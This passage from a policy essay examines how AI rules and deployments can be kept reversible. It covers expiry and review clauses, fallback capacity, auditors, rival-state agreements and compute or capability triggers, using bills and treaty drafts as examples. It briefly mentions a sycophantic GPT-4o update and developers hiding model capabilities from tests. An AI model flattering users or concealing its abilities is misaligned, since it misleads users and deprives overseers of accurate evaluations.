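Watney's favourite example of such a measure is a fully working Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that assesses AI models. He estimates that it would cost only about $84 million a year, and blames inertia and low political interest for the failure to fund it.

Better-informed regulators are desirable, but AI deployments, like rules, are hard to undo. While a government waits, hospitals and banks may come to depend on AI systems, making some of the rules it held in reserve too disruptive to use. Croy's criticism of Collingridge applies here too. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so advice to keep options open is empty until someone says which options are worth having. Winter and Bullock protect the government's option to regulate later, which may not be the same as the public's option to stop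 using a system.

Writing about who can change course, Tran says a person who finds a fault needs a way to record the evidence and reach someone with the authority to act. Whoever decides must give reasons and be able to carry out the decision. Tran imagines two hospitals that can't correct a mistake. In one, a committee can suspend an AI system but has no safe way to run the service without it. In the other, the hospital could easily move to another system, but nobody has a duty to consider a complaint.

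*When Frontiers Do Not Convert* (Bellanca, 2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula, multiplying how open a deployment is by how well people can correct it. If each is scored from 0 to 1, Tran's hospitals might, to use invented scores, get 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, for a product of 0.09, while a hospital that scored 0.5 on both would get 0.25. The formula shows why a good result on one of the four tests of reversibility cannot make up for a very bad result on another.

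### Expiry dates in current AI rules

Few current rules for AI have an end date, although several provide for review.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no expiry date. The European Commission must report on how the Act is working by August 2029 and every four years after that. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. A law can therefore lose its effect for years without anyone repealing it.

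Lawmakers can delay a law without backing away from it. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, argues for "sunrise clauses", under which a law takes effect only when its regulator has shown it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency, for instance, fell behind its deadlines for writing rules, and a court postponed the rules. But opponents of a law with a sunrise clause could keep it from ever taking effect by refusing to fund the regulator.

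The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). A company can presumably drop these commitments whenever it is willing to accept the embarrassment. The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

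None of the main AI bills in Congress is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors described the bill as "built to adapt" and a floor that states could build on, but did not announce an expiry date.

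The clearest end date applies to a limit on regulation. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override state laws. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

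| Rule or bill | Status | End or exit | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | No expiry date; regular reviews | The law continues |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies can leave | The commitments continue |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Sponsors announced no expiry date | Models stay available unless the government steps in |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | An approval for each new model | New models stay unreleased |
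| House draft of June 2026 | Discussion draft | Limit on state laws ends after three years | States regain the power |

The last column matters at least as much as the expiry dates. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer has to persuade the government before releasing a model, while under an emergency power the government has to find the danger and act. For a hosted model, the difference is how quickly the government can step in, but an open-weight model can't be recalled once it is released.

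An approval could also expire. If the government licensed a model for two years, someone would have to review how people were using it before renewing the licence, whereas a permanent licence would require only the review before release.

### A renewal rule that is harder to change than the rules it governs

Banks, treaties, armies and the recent proposals suggest six conditions that would help a reversible regime last. One is that the procedure for reviewing and renewing rules should be harder to change than the rules themselves, as Norway's amendment procedure is. Otherwise, a majority that dislikes a coming review can cancel it.

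MacAskill's draft treaty tries to keep such a regime in place. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, and amendments to the treaty would need two thirds. Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founding members 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote.

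The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from removing the deadline for definitive terms by itself. If companies bought the whole 23%, and members counted only the shares that carry votes, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. MacAskill's summary also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty text omits that requirement. The omission is easy to fix now, while the treaty is a draft, but would be very hard to fix later.

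The EU AI Act separates rules from procedure more successfully. The Commission can change certain lists and thresholds by itself, but its power to do so comes from the Act, which only new legislation can amend. That power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects.

Protecting the procedure makes it harder to fix if it is wrong. A review every four years might suit car safety but be far too slow for AI. One answer is to protect a maximum interval between reviews, so that an ordinary majority could shorten the interval but not extend it past the maximum.

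### No permanence before the first reviews

Supporters of an AI rule might try to make it permanent while it was popular, as Congress did with the Federal Reserve Banks in the McFadden Act. A ban on making rules permanent early would stop them. For instance, a law could limit each extension to five years until the legislature has held three full reviews.

In most countries, an ordinary law barring lawmakers from making the regime permanent would not bind a later legislature, which could repeal the bar and the regime's expiry date in one vote. The bar would work better in a treaty or a constitution. Even in an ordinary law it might have some effect, because supporters of permanence would have to break an explicit promise in public.

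Companies have a stronger complaint, which Kysar shares, that they cannot plan around a law that may end. Frazier suggests stating in advance what the review will measure and having independent researchers measure it. This would help firms predict the result, but not by much if the legislature ignored the evidence.

The same ban on early conversion to permanent status could apply to an AI deployment. An agency that gave its claims work to an AI system might have to keep its manual process for a fixed trial period, even if the first year went well. Early success can be poor evidence, as it was when GPT-4o's sycophantic update did well in early tests with users. Governments also don't need to copy the AI Act, which began with no end date and so left no early conversion to prevent.

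### Fallback capacity that someone pays for and rehearses

Fallback capacity means the staff, skills, systems and suppliers needed to carry on after an arrangement is withdrawn. It is expensive, and most years nobody uses it.

Suppose fallback capacity for an AI-run service costs 5 a year. Each year there is a 4% chance that the service will need to leave its AI system, and being trapped costs 150 more than leaving. The fallback is worth 0.04 × 150 = 6 a year to society, more than it costs. But if the operator bears only a third of the loss, and patients or taxpayers bear the rest, the fallback is worth only 2 a year to the operator, so a sensible operator will let it decay.

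An operator who cuts the fallback will usually seem to have been right. The chance of not needing it for ten years is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so about two in three operators who cut it would have saved 50 and lost nothing by then.

A government could pay the operator slightly more than 3 a year to keep the fallback going, or make the operator bear more than five sixths of the loss. It could also require the fallback, but then it would have to check that the fallback works. The fallback costs 5 and has a value of 6 when it works, so it is worth having only if it works at least five times out of six. Emergency procedures that nobody has opened since the system arrived would probably not meet that standard.

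Tran counts a tested move to another system, a funded plan for continuing the service and staff who still have the skills as strong evidence that a customer can leave a supplier. A list of other suppliers, or a contract that allows the customer to leave, is much weaker evidence. Tran also notes that a domestic supplier isn't necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one, which is a useful warning to governments that treat buying at home as a fallback.

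Nobody knows whether the chance is really 4%. If it were 3%, the fallback would be worth 4.5 and society would be better off without it. Croy raised the same difficulty against Collingridge, and his more modest advice is to keep some options correctable, but not necessarily all of them. A country with ten claims offices might keep one working by hand, which would cost less than keeping all ten ready and would preserve staff who could teach the others. This would also slow what Bellanca calls "depletion", the gradual loss of public skills that makes later correction harder.

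Current proposals seem to neglect the fallback condition most. The publicised parts of the SAFE AI Act mainly concern developers and include safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. But a regulator with the legal authority to stop a model that hundreds of hospitals relied on would be in the same position as Tran's first hospital, and might not dare to use that authority.

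### People who gain from review and can insist on it

Britain's yearly vote on the army has lasted partly because MPs benefit from it. A reversible AI deployment regime would also need people who benefit from keeping it in place.

Outside auditors are the group most likely to defend regular reviews, because they are paid to conduct them. The White House deadline could therefore create an industry with a reason to keep the reviews going. Watney compares auditors checking AI companies to Madison's idea of using one ambition to counteract another. Rival suppliers would also welcome a date when customers had to reconsider their choice, as would state governments that wanted stronger rules.

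People with an interest in review also need leverage. Tran gives the example of ethics staff in AI companies, who may see a risk but have no power over the decision and may suffer personally for raising it. Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a related problem, because the company can replace them the next year. Bellanca argues more generally that passing information up to whoever controls a system does not correct anything. The people with the information need power to change what happens, such as a right to roll the system back.

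The reviews could also become a formality. According to Frazier, nine US agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Frazier takes the later figure as a sign that legislatures also get many statutes wrong. This goes a little far, since an agency can clarify a rule without finding that it was a mistake. But the contrast between the two sets of reviews shows that a duty to review can produce very different results depending on who carries it out.

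Auditors would also have an interest in making reviews longer and more frequent than necessary. Tran suggests asking what each review added, such as a new safeguard, a tested fallback or a well-supported decision to carry on, and not leaving that judgment to the supplier alone.

### Rivals bound by the same terms

Collingridge listed competition among the obstacles to changing course, because firms and countries competing to improve one path stop looking at others. For AI, the larger worry is that a company or country that stays cautious will fall behind.

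*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes a coalition, led by the two countries, that would track AI chips, inspect their use and put pressure on countries that stayed out.

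MacAskill is more hopeful that rivals could restrain each other, because they would face the choice many times. Suppose two countries each get a benefit of 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Over ten years, each gets 30 if both hold back. A country that cheats in the first year gets 5, then 1 a year once the other responds, for a total of 14. But if a year's head start gave the cheat a permanent lead worth 40, cheating would be the better choice. MacAskill worries that progress could be fast enough to make cheating tempting, but he expects that spies would discover it quickly.

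A fixed expiry date can undermine an agreement between rivals. If both countries know that their agreement will end after ten years, each will do better by racing in the tenth, since the other could not punish it later. Knowing this, neither has much reason to hold back in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning can undo the agreement in each earlier year. An agreement between rivals therefore seems safer if it continues unless the members vote to end it, with compulsory reviews. Some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty wanted this arrangement, known as the "green light", in 1995.

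Binding more rivals also makes an agreement harder to revise, because more of them have to consent. Scher and colleagues would keep their agreement flexible by letting a small executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, change it. Other countries would be accepting terms that two powers could rewrite. MacAskill would offer other countries more. Those that did not train advanced models themselves would get a share of the profits from the project he proposes, access to some of its models and a promise that its members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused the deal would lose all AI-related trade.

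Current rules fall well short of this. A licence under the MONITOR Act would bind developers that release models in the United States, but regulators could not use it to recall an open-weight model that a foreign developer had published elsewhere.

### Triggers tied to capability as well as dates

A review date can arrive long after the event that made a review necessary. MacAskill suggests "if-then" agreements that take effect only when a specified event happens. A limit on claiming resources in space, for example, might begin once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. This can make an agreement easier to reach, since people who think the event will never happen expect to give up nothing by signing.

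A trigger has to be measured, and people will argue over the measurement. MacAskill's treaty would start the five-year countdown when AI could do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. If it were unclear whether AI had reached that point, an expert committee would decide. The fixed date of 2045 matters because a treaty member that liked the interim terms would have an incentive to tell the committee that AI had not reached it.

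Scher and colleagues would limit training runs by the amount of computation they use, which is easier to measure than a model's ability. They would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². But better methods let developers get more ability from the same computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a run at the limit three years from now would produce a model as capable as one from a run 27 times as large today. The limits would have to fall to stay equally strict, and the proposal allows for changing them. The EU AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can change that figure.

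A fixed review date doesn't adjust to a sudden advance, and a capability trigger may fail if a developer hides what its model can do or the test is bad. A rule that requires a review at whichever comes first would cover more cases than either alone, though it would occasionally require a review when little has changed.

### Safeguards that people can repeal

A regime that is easy to change is also easy to weaken. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. A June 2026 House draft would have extended it through fiscal 2035, but Roll Call (2026) reported that a long-term renewal had stalled. The Act's supporters have to keep finding other bills to attach an extension to.

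Suppose a legal safeguard comes up for renewal every two years and is renewed 95% of the time. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A lapse of a few months is a nuisance for most laws, but it may be long enough to cause lasting harm if the law is what stops a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

This suggests that a rule preventing an irreversible step should continue until a vote ends it, while a rule granting a power, such as permission to use AI for surveillance, should expire unless a vote renews it. People will disagree about some cases. A ban on open-weight models, for example, prevents an irreversible release but also gives power to the companies that host closed models.

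Watney hopes to protect safeguards through politics. If supporters of both parties help build an institution, the next government may revise it rather than abolish it. He is probably right that this protects an institution better than legal wording does. But a bill cannot guarantee broad support, and AI policy was already dividing Congress in 2026.

### Limits that may deserve to be permanent

Some commitments are valuable only if nobody can take them back. MacAskill imagines China letting the United States develop superintelligence first, in exchange for a share of the benefits and respect for Chinese sovereignty. He thinks this would suit the United States too, because a guaranteed 80% of very large benefits is better than an 80% chance of all of them. But no Chinese government would accept a promise that the next US president could cancel, so a reauthorisation clause would make this agreement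 impossible.

It is harder to decide whether a ban on superintelligence should be reversible. Scher and colleagues cite surveys in which many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction, which would be irreversible, at around 10%. On their view, a ban that lapsed at a bad moment could remove every other option. Winter and Bullock argue, however, that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that its benefits may be as unlimited as its risks. If so, a permanent ban could also cause an irreversible loss.

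The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. This condition avoids both an arbitrary end date and a permanent halt, but somebody has to decide when it has been met. At first that would be the United States and China, which have the most to gain from ending the halt early.
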